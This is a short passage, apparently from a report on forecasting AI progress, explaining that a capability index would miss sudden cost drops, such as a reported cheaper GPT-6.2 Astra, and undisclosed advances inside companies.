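The set would also miss a sudden fall in cost. A model's ECI would stay the same even if the model became twenty times cheaper overnight. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that its new GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The first two questions would also miss a leap inside a company that kept its model private, and the judges could count such a leap only if they learned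 of it.
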